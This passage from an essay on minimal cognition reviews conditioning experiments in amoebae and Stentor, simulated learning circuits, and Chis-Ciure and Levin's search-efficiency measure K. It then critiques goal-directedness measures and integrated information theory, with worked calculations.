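Loy and colleagues' single-celled cases were *Paramecium* and *Physarum*. Other experiments used amoebae, which normally crawl towards the negative electrode in an electric field. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) switched on the field while a substance that attracts amoebae was at the positive electrode. Many of the cells then went to the positive electrode when the field was on, even without the substance. *Cell Motility and Cancer* reports that the experiments followed more than 700 cells, and that the cells forgot the new behaviour in time. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to three species.

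Cheng considers this probably the best evidence so far, because the amoebae went against their natural tendency. A cell that had only become more excitable should have crawled more vigorously to its usual electrode. However, the two papers share several authors, and a positive result from an unconnected laboratory would be stronger evidence than one in a fourth species.

The newest claim comes from a preprint on *Stentor* that has not yet been peer reviewed. Gershman and his Harvard colleagues gave cells a weak tap and, one second later, a strong one. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about the time a cell needs to stretch out again. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports that the cells came to contract at the weak tap, and that this response later faded. Gershman says in Rambler's Russian news report *Одноклеточный организм без мозга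 оказался способен к условным рефлексам* that weak taps alone do not produce this rise and fall in contractions.

That comparison does not rule out sensitisation. Only the trained cells received strong taps, which may make a cell react more strongly to every later tap. A control group given the same number of strong taps, at times unrelated to the weak ones, would show whether sensitisation explains the difference. Until that result has been reported and another laboratory has confirmed it, the double-tap experiment is only a promising lead.

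### Learning with a handful of proteins

In *Engineering Basal Cognition*, Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026) asked how few parts a cell would need to show the simpler kinds of learning. They designed gene circuits for *E. coli* from well-known components and simulated them, but did not build them in living cells.

In the circuit for habituation, a chemical signal enters the cell and binds to a receptor protein. Together they switch on two genes. One codes for a fluorescent protein, whose glow is the response, and the other codes for a protein, I, that suppresses the glow. The cell breaks down I a hundred times more slowly than the others. In the simulation, the signal is present for one unit of time in every ten. Between pulses the glow fades almost completely, but about 91 per cent of I remains, so I builds up from pulse to pulse. The cell makes the fluorescent protein at a rate proportional to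 1/(1 + I²), so production runs at full speed when I is 0, half speed when I is 1 and a tenth of full speed when I is 3. Each pulse therefore produces a weaker glow than the one before.

A small change to the circuit produces sensitisation. Component I now blocks a repressor of the receptor, so the cell makes more receptors after each pulse and the glow gets stronger. If component I also suppresses the glow directly, as in the first circuit, the response rises over several pulses and then falls. This is the same general shape as the *Stentor* result, though the circuit receives only one kind of stimulus and so has nothing to associate. The circuit is not a model of *Stentor*, but it shows that a rise followed by a fall is poor evidence of association without the right control.

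A chain of two steps is enough to produce even the advantage of spaced training. Suppose each pulse adds some of an activator, which decays by half every hour, and the response builds up as long as the amount of activator is at least 1. One large dose of 4 stays at or above 1 for two hours. Two doses of 2, an hour apart, keep the activator there for longer. The first has fallen to 1 when the second arrives and raises the total to 3, which takes almost 1.6 hours to fall to 1 again. The response therefore builds for nearly 2.6 hours, and in Pla-Mauri and Solé's simplified equations it peaks at 83 per cent of its maximum, compared with 75 per cent for the single dose. If the gap is too long, the first dose is gone before the second comes and the advantage disappears. Gelber had treated the benefit of spacing as a parallel between her paramecia and animals, but a mechanism this simple can produce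 it, so we can infer little from the parallel about how sophisticated a paramecium is.

Pla-Mauri and Solé are cautious about whether bacteria habituate in nature. Natural cells contain many circuits with the right connections, but habituation also requires a protein that persists through several pulses, and making so much of it takes energy. *E. coli* can also divide about every two hours, which dilutes its proteins about as fast as such a circuit works. A *Stentor* takes two or three days to reproduce, so it has far more time to benefit from what it has learned.

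The simplicity of these circuits alone is a bad reason to call the behavioural definition of learning too weak. When the sea slug *Aplysia* gets used to a light touch, the cause is reduced activity at its synapses, and biologists readily call that learning. Anyone who defined learning to include the slug but exclude *Stentor* would have to explain why synapses matter, and the range requirement rules out answers such as that humans have them.

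The circuits cast doubt on inferring intelligence from learning. If five or six molecules are enough for habituation, then the fact that a cell habituates is little evidence of what else it can do. The circuit also falls short of Gershman and colleagues' definition, which requires an adaptive change, because an engineered bacterium gains nothing by glowing less, whereas *Stentor* gets to eat when it ignores harmless taps. An ordinary thermostat fails for a different reason, since it responds to the hundredth cold reading exactly as it did to the first.

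### Two tests for cognition

Biologists and philosophers disagree widely about what counts as cognition. The philosopher Pamela Lyon's broadly operational definition (2020) includes whatever mechanisms an organism has for sensing its surroundings, valuing what it finds there and dealing with it so as to survive, grow and reproduce. The philosopher Fred Adams, in *Cognition wars* (2018), requires more than information processing. He holds that a cognitive system must have internal states that represent something and can therefore also misrepresent it. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it in this sense, because smoke cannot misrepresent fire.

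| Case | State of the evidence | Lyon | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* climbing a gradient | Secure | Yes | No |
| *Physarum* finding a short path | Secure | Yes | No |
| Habituation in *Physarum* and *Stentor* | Secure | Yes | Probably not |
| *Stentor*'s ordered escape responses | Good, after a long dispute | Yes | Probably not |
| Conditioning in *Paramecium*, amoebae and *Stentor* | Disputed or awaiting independent replication | Yes | Perhaps |
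| Simulated gene circuit | Works on a computer | No | No |

The verdicts in the table come from applying the two definitions to the experiments, and some of those under Adams's definition are open to argument. Macnab and Koshland's bacteria swam as if up a gradient that was not there, which might look like a mistake. Adams could reply that their receptors correctly registered a rise in concentration, and that only an observer took the rise to mean food ahead. The conditioned amoeba is a better candidate for making a mistake. It crawls towards the positive electrode with nothing there to attract it, and the simplest description is that it expects something and is wrong. But a sceptic can say that training reversed a chemical preference inside the cell and that the observer added the expectation. No experiment on amoebae has distinguished between these two descriptions, and it is not obvious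 how one could.

Lyon's definition gives clear answers about cells, but only because it is framed in terms of organisms and their needs. That framing also excludes language models, whatever they do. Adams's definition could in principle apply to machines, but as with cells, someone would first have to establish what an internal state represents.

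## Intelligence as search efficiency from cells to machines

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James treated the pursuit of a fixed end by varying means as the mark of a mind. He compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card blocks the filings, they press against it and stay there, whereas Romeo climbs a wall or goes around it. James's test could in principle apply to a cell or a machine, because it requires neither the survival needs in Lyon's definition of cognition nor the internal representations in Adams's.

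The biologist Michael Levin and his collaborators have extended this idea beyond movement. In their view, a system is intelligent to the extent that it can find its way through a problem space, which consists of the states the system can be in, the moves open to it, the resources each move uses and the states that count as success. A maze is a problem space, and so are the possible patterns of gene activity in a cell and the possible shapes of a growing body. For example, when experimenters make an animal's cells far larger than normal, one giant cell can bend into a structure that several cells usually form. The body reaches its usual shape by an unusual route, as James's test requires.

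Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the scale of the goals that a system can reliably reach despite obstacles and damage to its own parts. The name comes from physics, where a light cone marks the region of space and time that a signal can reach. A bacterium swimming towards sugar has a cone that spans micrometres and seconds, while a person who plants an oak wood for their grandchildren has one that spans hectares and decades. The cone describes how large a system's goals are, but not how well the system pursues them.

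### Blind search as the yardstick

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a number for that. They start from the way the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described human problem-solving in 1972, and define a problem space by five things:

- the states that matter to the problem, including the starting states and the goal states
- the operators, or elementary moves, each with a cost
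- the constraints, which rule out physically impossible moves
- the evaluation, which ranks states by how good they are for the system
- the horizon, or how many steps ahead the system can look

Newell and Simon's version consisted mainly of states and operators. Chis-Ciure and Levin added the other three because they think organisms often solve a problem by changing its terms, for instance by loosening a constraint.

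The measure, search efficiency, is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_agent is the average cost the system pays to reach a goal state and τ_blind is the average cost of getting there by random moves in the same space. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each further point means a tenfold saving. A system that does worse than chance has a negative K. The cost can be in joules or in molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel, though both of the paper's worked examples count seconds.

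The horizon does not appear in the formula, and the two values that Chis-Ciure and Levin give for it are weak evidence of foresight. Both are based on how long a biological process takes, and a process can be slow without involving any foresight. They assign an amoeba a horizon of about one step because a chemical signal takes a third of a second to diffuse across the cell. They assign a flatworm about 22,000 one-second steps because its stem cells spend roughly six hours in one phase of the division cycle. They call such estimates educated guesses.

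### An amoeba crosses a tenth of a millimetre

The first worked example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba about 10 micrometres (µm) long, which crawls up a gradient of the signalling chemical cyclic AMP to a target 100 µm away. Chis-Ciure and Levin model blind search as a random walk, which takes about L²/D to cover a distance L, where D measures how fast random walkers spread out. With D between 30 and 40 µm² per minute, the blind search takes about 17,500 seconds, or nearly five hours. They put the real trip at 100 seconds, so K is log₁₀(17,500/100), or about 2.2.

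The 100-second travel time is almost certainly too short. It implies a speed of 60 µm a minute, but in the same paper the cell pushes out a 3 µm protrusion roughly every 15 seconds, which allows at most 12 µm a minute. *Dictyostelium* typically crawls at around 10 µm a minute. At that speed the trip takes 600 seconds and K is about 1.5, so the amoeba is about 30 times as efficient as blind search rather than 175 times.

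The figure for blind search is uncertain too. Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues (2021), in *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum*, measured a D of 19 µm² per minute at normal oxygen levels and 40 µm² per minute at 0.4 per cent oxygen. They also found that the amoebae climbed an oxygen gradient at a net speed of only 1.1 µm per minute. The first row of the table gives Chis-Ciure and Levin's own result, and the other rows use different figures in their formula.

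| Trip of about 100 µm | Blind search (seconds) | Amoeba (seconds) | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17,500 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Amoeba crawls at 10 µm a minute | 17,500 | 600 | 1.5 |
| Same, with D measured at normal oxygen | 31,000 | 600 | 1.7 |
| Climbing an oxygen gradient in low oxygen | 15,000 | 5,500 | 0.4 |
| Finding a patch 20 µm wide in the middle of a 2 mm dish | 2,000,000 | 600 | 3.5 |

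The bottom row matters most. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another version of the random-walk formula would lower K by about 0.3, and they conclude that the order of magnitude is robust. But L²/D is roughly the time a walker needs to get 100 µm away from its starting point in any direction. Hitting one small patch takes much longer, because a blind walker keeps missing it and wandering off. A wider dish lengthens this blind search and so raises the amoeba's score, even if the amoeba crawls exactly as before.

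A longer trip also raises K. Blind search takes time proportional to the square of the distance L, while a cell crawling steadily at speed v takes L/v, so K is log₁₀(Lv/D). When the distance increases from 0.1 mm to 1 mm, the amoeba's K rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K is automatically normalized for task difficulty because blind search and the agent's own search both need more resources as the space grows. Both times do grow here, but the blind search time grows faster, so K still increases with distance.

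The steepness of the gradient also affects the result. Amselem, Theves and colleagues (2012), in *A Stochastic Description of Dictyostelium Chemotaxis*, tracked large numbers of amoebae in cyclic AMP gradients of many strengths and found that the cells moved fastest and most directly at one particular steepness. An amoeba therefore has a range of K values for this one task. The study also included a run without a gradient, which would be a better source for the blind figure than an oxygen experiment because both numbers in the ratio would then come from the same kind of cell.

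### A flatworm regrows its head

The second example fits James's idea better, since it involves an obstacle that the animal's ancestors probably never met. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) kept *Dugesia japonica* flatworms in barium chloride, which blocks the channels through which potassium passes in and out of cells. Within three days, about 83 per cent of the worms had lost their heads. New tissue appeared at the wound after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. If they then spent 30 days in fresh water, they lost the tolerance, and a second dose destroyed the head within a day.

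About 2,700 gene transcripts, the working copies that cells make of genes, differed in abundance between the tolerant heads and ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires a change in exactly ten of these transcripts. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination per 30-hour division cycle, trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

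Nobody has measured how many genes have to change. Ten is an assumption, and almost the whole score depends on it. The number of genes in the pool is also uncertain. In the preprint *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) repeated the barium test, sequenced worms individually rather than together, and found 132 genes that differed between tolerant and untreated worms. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the earlier study looked at heads and the later one at whole worms, which may hide changes confined to the head. Either count could still be used as the pool size, and the table shows the effect on K. Apart from the first row, the results are recalculated using Chis-Ciure and Levin's method and their figure of 37 days.

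| Genes in the pool | Genes that must change | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 10 | 21 |
| 2,700 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 2,700 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 132 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 132 | 3 | −0.9 |

In the bottom row, blind search would try every combination in under five days, so the worm does worse than chance. The method also assumes that only one combination works. If a million work, blind search finds one a million times sooner, and the published value of 21 drops to 15.

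Chis-Ciure and Levin call their baseline extravagantly conservative. It is conservative in letting the blind searcher choose from the 2,700 relevant transcripts and ignore the other 135,000 or so. But it also assumes that only one combination works and that partial progress earns no reward, which is not conservative because it makes the search about as hard as possible.

It is unclear whether the worms search for a solution at all. Kapsetaki and colleagues sequenced 12 worms that had each regrown a head alone in barium. Ten shared one pattern of gene activity, and the other two may have had a second. In a separate comparison, worms living in groups of 30 differed consistently from isolated ones in only two transcripts. Kapsetaki and colleagues write that the results do not fit the idea that there are many possible solutions and each worm finds its own. An efficient search might always lead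 to the same solution, but so would an inherited general response to disturbed ion levels, which requires no search. Sequencing kills the worm, so nobody has yet followed one animal's gene activity from the first dose to the new head. Levin is an author of all three papers, and no independent laboratory has yet reported on how the worms do it.

### Thermostats, sorted lists and proteins

K should give a sensible result for a thermostat, one of the two firm anchor cases. Suppose a room is at 15°C and the target is 20°C. Each minute of heating warms the room by 0.1°C, and each minute without heating cools it by the same amount, though never below 15°C. A thermostat leaves the heating on and reaches 20°C in 50 minutes. A switch that flips at random takes about 2,500 minutes on average. The thermostat's K is therefore 1.7, the same as the amoeba's.

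The following calculations are illustrations and do not come from Chis-Ciure and Levin. A computer can find an entry in a sorted list of a million items by binary search, which looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeats. This takes about 20 looks, compared with an average of a million for picking items at random, so K is about 4.7. That is much higher than the amoeba's K, though the program is simple enough that students write it in their first term.

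A protein is a chain that has to fold into a particular shape before it can work. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that it cannot find this shape by trying every possibility. In a common version of his count, a chain with 100 links that can each take three positions has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take 5 × 10³⁴ seconds. If the protein folds in one second, its K is about 35, far above the flatworm's. Biochemists explain the speed by the forces between the links, which make some partial folds more stable than others, so the chain tends to move towards its final shape, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

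Chis-Ciure and Levin could accept this result. They think cognition may begin below the level of the cell, in molecular networks or even materials, and a folding protein does reach the same end from many starting points. The order of the scores is harder to accept, with a molecule at 35, a worm at 21 and an amoeba at 1.5. If these are degrees of one quantity, that quantity is very different from what people usually mean by intelligence.

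Machines that handle language would score near the top. If a language model writes an answer of 20 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, and only one such answer is acceptable, choosing word-pieces at random would take about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so the model's K is 100. A program that prints the same answer from a file also gets 100. In both cases the search happened earlier, during training or by a programmer, and K measures only the last step. K also leaves out the long evolution that gave the amoeba its sense of direction. Chollet's measure, by contrast, includes a term for what a system already has when it starts.

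K also omits the most important feature of James's account, varying the means to an end. The thermostat has only one way to warm the room and the amoeba in the example meets no obstacle, so neither has to vary its means. Chis-Ciure and Levin do mention unforeseen obstacles in their verbal definition, and they treat an obstacle as an extra constraint that the system discovers on the way. One could test for this feature by measuring K, blocking the usual route and measuring K again. A system whose K did not fall much would pass something like the test that the iron filings fail.

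### Replies from Chis-Ciure and Levin

Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate part of this criticism. They say that K holds only relative to a stated problem space and is only as good as its blind baseline, which must have the same constraints and resource demands as the system itself. For example, a random search in a circuit of 10,000 neurons might vary connection strengths, firing rates or the exact sequences of signals, and each choice changes K by a different amount. They see it as a virtue of the measure that researchers must make such choices openly, where others can dispute them.

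This reply is fair up to a point. A critic can recalculate the flatworm's score only because the paper states the ten genes and 30-hour cycles it used. But in two examples, the paper describes one problem space and calculates with another. It describes the amoeba's states as about 500 patches on its membrane, but calculates K from positions in a dish. It describes the flatworm's states as cell densities and voltages, but counts combinations of genes.

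The reply also limits K more than Chis-Ciure and Levin seem to want, since they hope to place an amoeba, a flatworm and a mammal's cortex on one axis. If two systems work in the same problem space, they have the same blind cost. It cancels out when one K is subtracted from the other, so the difference depends only on the ratio of the systems' own costs. Two strains of amoeba in one dish, for example, can be compared with a stopwatch, without K. The blind cost matters only in comparisons between different spaces, where K is less reliable because the blind cost depends on choices such as the number of genes or the width of the dish.

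*Cognition spaces* (2026), a more recent paper that Levin co-wrote, compares natural, artificial and hybrid systems along several organizational and informational dimensions instead of using a single number. This is less convenient, but it avoids having to rate an amoeba's crawling and a flatworm's head regeneration on the same scale, K.

### Figdor's objection from evolution

The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to comparisons of this kind, and better baselines would not resolve her objection. Biologists use descent to decide whether two traits are the same. A bat's wing is the same trait as a human arm, since both are forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor, but it is not the same trait as a fly's wing, which evolved separately and shares only its function. Figdor holds that cognitive abilities are also traits, and that they evolved together with the particular structures that carry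 them out. A researcher who sees a cell do something useful with past information and calls it memory may therefore be mistaking a similar function for the same trait. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that Figdor calls this a "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions".

They reply that their framework respects evolutionary history, because researchers have to fill in the constraints, the evaluation and the horizon from measurements of the organism in question. This doesn't really answer the objection, because the tension in an amoeba's membrane is a fact about the amoeba today, and K would be the same whatever its ancestry.

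They might do better to deny that intelligence, as they define it, is a trait of the kind Figdor has in mind. An engineer can compare the lift of a bat's wing, a fly's wing and an aeroplane's without claiming that they are the same organ, and search efficiency could be a quantity like lift. Figdor's objection would then still apply to anyone who argues from a high K that cells have memories or make decisions in the way that animals do, but not to K itself. A purely evolutionary standard also cannot be applied to machines, which have no ancestors in the biological sense, so it cannot meet the range requirement.

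### Who says the system has a goal?

K can't be calculated until someone specifies the goal states, and almost any process looks efficient if an observer treats its end state as its goal. For example, a stone rolling down a hillside reaches the hollow where it stops far more efficiently than a random walk would.

John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", also leaves open what it means for a system to have a goal. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarizes a short 2016 piece in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton tried to fill this gap. Sutton drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people can describe the same system from several stances. One is the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what a system will do from its goals and beliefs rather than from its parts. For Sutton, a system is goal-seeking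 if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms, so whether it has a goal depends partly on the observer. A home's residents do best to think of their thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it needs to know about the wiring.

Levin accepts this. Citing Dennett, he and Chis-Ciure treat any claim about a system's mind as a claim about which tools work best for dealing with it. But they also have evidence that seems to show a goal inside the animal. Researchers used a drug to alter the pattern of voltages across a flatworm's body. The worm kept its one head and looked normal, but when they cut it, the piece grew two heads, and later rounds of cutting continued to produce two-headed worms. Chis-Ciure and Levin see the voltage pattern as a stored picture of the body to be built, which can differ from the body that exists,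 and they offer it as an answer to Adams's demand for representations. This experiment is better evidence of a goal than any value of K. Even so, a thermostat's dial also stores a target that can differ from the present temperature and is easy to change by hand.

Laurent Orseau, Shane Legg and colleagues tried to turn Dennett's stances into calculations in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate the probability that an observed system is one or the other. In an invented example, an object moves around a grid while someone shifts the walls. The best agent description, "it is trying to reach the corner", gives each move a probability of 0.9, and the best device description gives each a probability of 0.5.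 If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the agent description is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as probable after ten moves. For a thermostat, the device description would presumably be at least as probable as the agent description, since "switch on below 20 degrees" is very short and predicts everything the thermostat does.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of a choice between two labels. Their measure is roughly how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For example, a mouse can go left or right and knows which side the cheese is on. If it always goes to the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese improves the observer's predictions by one bit of information per choice. If it goes there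 three times out of four, the improvement is about 0.19 bits, and if it goes there half the time, there is none. An observer who doesn't know the goal can try many candidates and keep the one that predicts best.

Both methods would improve on simply declaring a goal, because the system's behaviour can provide evidence against the proposed goal, but both still depend on an observer's judgement. In the second method, somebody has to decide which events count as the system's choices before measuring anything. If each bounce of the rolling stone counted as a choice between left and right, assuming that the stone wants to get lower would predict its behaviour very well. For an amoeba, one biologist might count each new protrusion as a choice, while another might treat protrusions as mere chemistry and count only turns of the whole cell.

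With a language model, the experimenter can state the goal in the prompt. Tom Everitt and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They first tested each model on separate parts of a task, then checked whether it used those abilities on the whole task. Most of the models, which are now old, fell short of what their abilities allowed. This test is useful for machines that follow instructions, but it can't be used on an amoeba because an amoeba can't be told what goal to pursue.

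## Consciousness as integrated information

What an observer finds useful may partly determine whether a system has a goal, but presumably not whether it feels anything. A definition of consciousness therefore has to pick out a fact about the system itself. Chalmers's "hard problem" is to explain why physical processes produce experience at all. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set that problem aside as too much to ask of science. He posed a smaller one, the "pretty-hard problem" of finding a rule for deciding, from physical organization alone, which systems are conscious.

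Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, would test such a rule on cases where common sense has a firm answer. The rule should imply that people are conscious, that dogs are conscious but less so, and that rocks are not. He thinks this is basically the only test available, because there is no independent consciousness-meter to calibrate the predictions against.

In a comment on Aaronson's post, Chalmers said that it treats two tasks as one, constructing a theory that matches our intuitions about which systems are conscious and constructing a theory that is correct. Chalmers wants the correct theory, and wants it to also tell us which experiences a system has. He uses intuitions only as a guide, and allows that introspection or the simplicity of a theory's principles might outweigh them. Aaronson answered that if the world's thousand wisest people assured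 him that a bag of potato chips was more conscious than he was, he would conclude that they meant something else by the word "conscious".

Carnap's example supports letting a definition depart from ordinary usage, but only within limits. Zoologists could take whales out of the category "fish", but if they had also taken out cod and herring, they would have been defining something else. Similarly, a definition of consciousness may contradict what we expect about bacteria, but it has much less room to do so for thermostats.

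Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is the most explicit attempt to solve the pretty-hard problem. Its formula is meant to apply to any physical system.

### From features of experience to physical causes

Tononi and his collaborators start from experience and ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for it, whereas most researchers start from the brain and look for activity that accompanies experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, published in a journal in 2023. They begin with the fact that experience exists, add five features they take to be true of every conceivable experience, and turn each feature into a physical requirement.

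| Every experience | So the physical system must |
|---|---|
| exists for itself (intrinsicality) | affect itself, and not only things outside it |
| is specific (information) | select one past state as its cause and one next state as its effect |
| is unitary (integration) | do this as a whole, so that cutting it into parts loses something |
| is definite (exclusion) | have one boundary, and one scale in space and time |
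| is structured (composition) | contain groups of parts whose own causes and effects overlap |

For instance, a person who wakes up in a bedroom sees a white wall and a bed. The left and right halves of the scene form a single experience (integration), which does not include the wall behind the person's head (exclusion). Albantakis and colleagues leave emotion, the flow of time and the sense of self off the list because one can conceive of experiences without them.

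Albantakis and colleagues call the step from the left column to the right an "inference to a good explanation". It is not a deduction, so someone could accept the whole left column and still reject the right one. Exclusion is the least secure of the five. In a mostly sympathetic review, *Integrated information theory* (2026), Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues consider it reasonable but not obvious from introspection. The psychiatrist Michael Cerullo argues in *The Problem with Phi* that nobody has justified the main theoretical argument for connecting integrated information with consciousness.

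### Two units that copy each other

The basic idea is easiest to see in an older measure, which subtracts the information in the parts from the information in the whole. IIT now uses a more complex measure.

Suppose two units, A and B, can each be 0 or 1, and at every step each copies the other's last state. If A is now 1 and B is 0, then one step earlier A was 0 and B was 1. The present state of the pair narrows four equally likely past states down to one, which is 2 bits of information. But A's present state alone gives no information about A's own past, because A copied it from B, and the same is true of B. The whole carries 2 bits and the parts carry 0, so the integrated information is 2 bits.

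If each unit instead copies itself, the pair's present state still determines its past state, so the whole still carries 2 bits. But A's state now gives A's own past (1 bit), and B's gives B's (1 bit). The difference is 2 − 2 = 0, because the pair is really two separate systems described together.

### How IIT 4.0 finds a boundary

The current calculation follows the same idea but looks at causes and effects in one particular state:

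1. Choose a set of units and treat everything outside it as background.
2. Work out how likely each next state is if the set starts in its present state, and find the one whose probability the present state raises most, in a sense that also rewards high probability. Do the same for past states.
3. Cut the set by replacing some of its connections with random noise, then recalculate. If the chosen next state had probability *p* before the cut and *q* after it, the loss is *p* log₂(*p*/*q*). A fall from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, is a loss of 0.8 × log₂ 2, or 0.8.
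4. Try every possible cut and keep the one that does least damage, allowing for how many connections it could have severed. The smaller of the two losses, for the cause and for the effect, is the set's system integrated information, φₛ.
5. Repeat this for all overlapping sets of units and for every scale, and keep the set with the highest φₛ.

The last step applies the exclusion rule. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a network with three units. One unit alone has a φₛ of 0.06, one pair has 0.17, and all three together have 0.13. The pair has the highest value, so it is conscious according to IIT. The third unit is not part of that consciousness, although it is connected to the pair. The same comparison determines whether the relevant units in a brain are atoms, neurons or groups of neurons, and whether the relevant time step is a millisecond or a second.

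Once researchers have used φₛ to determine which set of units is conscious, they examine every group of units within it for causes and effects of its own, and for overlaps between them. According to IIT, the resulting structure is the experience. The integrated information of all its parts adds up to Φ (capital phi), the amount of consciousness.

Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes one strange consequence of the exclusion rule, using the people at a workshop on IIT as an example. If they communicated so intensely that the group's integrated information exceeded that of each member, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious. Whether a person is conscious would then depend on what the people around them were doing. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this conflicts with the theory's requirement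 that consciousness be intrinsic.

### A perfectly reliable switch scores zero

IIT's formula has changed since version 4.0. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* that a system can make a difference to itself only if it has more than one possible next state. They therefore add a quantity called differentiation, which is −log₂ *p* for a next state of probability *p*. They cap φₛ at the smaller of differentiation and the older quantity, which they now call specification.

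Their simplest case is a single unit that keeps its state with probability *p* and otherwise flips. A single unit can't be cut, so its φₛ is the smaller of the two numbers. The rows for 0.5, 0.9 and 1 come from putting those values into their formula.

| Chance of keeping its state | Specification | Differentiation | φₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
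| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A unit that fails about a quarter of the time scores highest. The two units that copy each other also drop to zero under this formula, because neither ever makes a mistake. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) notes that a deterministic system can be highly sensitive to cuts and still have no differentiation.

Mayner and colleagues changed the formula for conceptual reasons, to bring it closer to the requirement of intrinsicality, and not because an experiment had contradicted the old one. That is legitimate in a theory whose authors call it work in progress. But it means that in 2025 a large class of systems went from having some consciousness under the theory to having none, although nobody had learned anything new about them.

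### Why nobody has calculated Φ for a real system

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to cut them into two groups. A computer that checked a billion billion cuts a second would need about 10⁵⁵ times the age of the universe to check them all. This calculation covers only one state of the worm, at one scale, and ignores cuts into three or more parts. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) describes the computation needed to measure integrated information as growing super-exponentially with a system's information content.

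Legg and Hutter defended their own incomputable measure by distinguishing a definition from a test, and supporters of IIT could do the same. But Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not properly defined for real systems, and this defence doesn't answer that objection. The formula needs the probability of each next state given only the present one. If a researcher describes a brain by listing which neurons are firing now, the list leaves out their earlier activity, which also affects what they do next. Since IIT requires a comparison across all scales, one such description is enough to leave Φ without a value. Continuous quantities such as voltage are also a problem, because the formula starts by treating all states as equally likely, which is meaningless for a quantity without fixed limits.

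Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. Researchers calculate only proxies from brain recordings, including the perturbational complexity index that doctors use with brain-injured patients. Barrett and colleagues compare this with judging a country's standard of living by its gross domestic product, which is often informative but has no limit on how wrong it can be. Every conclusion about a cell, a brain or a computer that people attribute to IIT is therefore an extrapolation from tiny model networks.

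### From a photodiode to the cortex

A photodiode, a component that responds to light, is about the simplest detector there is. According to Aaronson, Tononi accepts that photodiodes and thermostats have a small amount of consciousness. Under the requirement of intrinsicality, however, light from outside counts as background, so a photodiode that only passes a signal on has no effect on itself and should score zero. One with an internal feedback loop can score above zero.

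An ordinary thermostat has a feedback loop, but the loop runs through the heater and the air in the room. Whether the thermostat is part of a conscious whole depends on which boundary has the highest φₛ, and nobody has worked that out. The thermostat's matter must still belong to some conscious patch, because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, IIT implies that conscious patches fill space without gaps. Most of these patches have so little consciousness that Tononi and others call them "ontological dust". Barrett and colleagues suggest reserving the word "consciousness" for the richer cases and using "proto-consciousness" for the dust. With that wording, IIT can come close to the expected verdict on the thermostat.

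A living cell is a better candidate because it contains many feedback loops. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that consciousness is graded and common among biological organisms. The closest thing to a calculation for a cell is a 2017 study in which William Marshall and colleagues applied an earlier version of IIT to a model of the fission yeast cell cycle, where each molecule is either on or off. They found a non-trivial causal structure with a stable boundary, which they linked to the biological idea of autonomy. Their result applies to a small model of a cell. In a real yeast cell, which has thousands of kinds of molecule, the highest φₛ might belong to the whole cell or to many small parts of it.

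Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin (2025) applied a related measure, causal emergence, to computer models of gene networks. It estimates how much information the whole network carries about its own future beyond what its parts carry. They trained the networks by pairing stimuli, the same kind of conditioning that biologists dispute in *Paramecium*, and causal emergence more than doubled on average. This connects learning with integration, but causal emergence is not Φ, and a rise in it is not evidence that the network began to feel anything.

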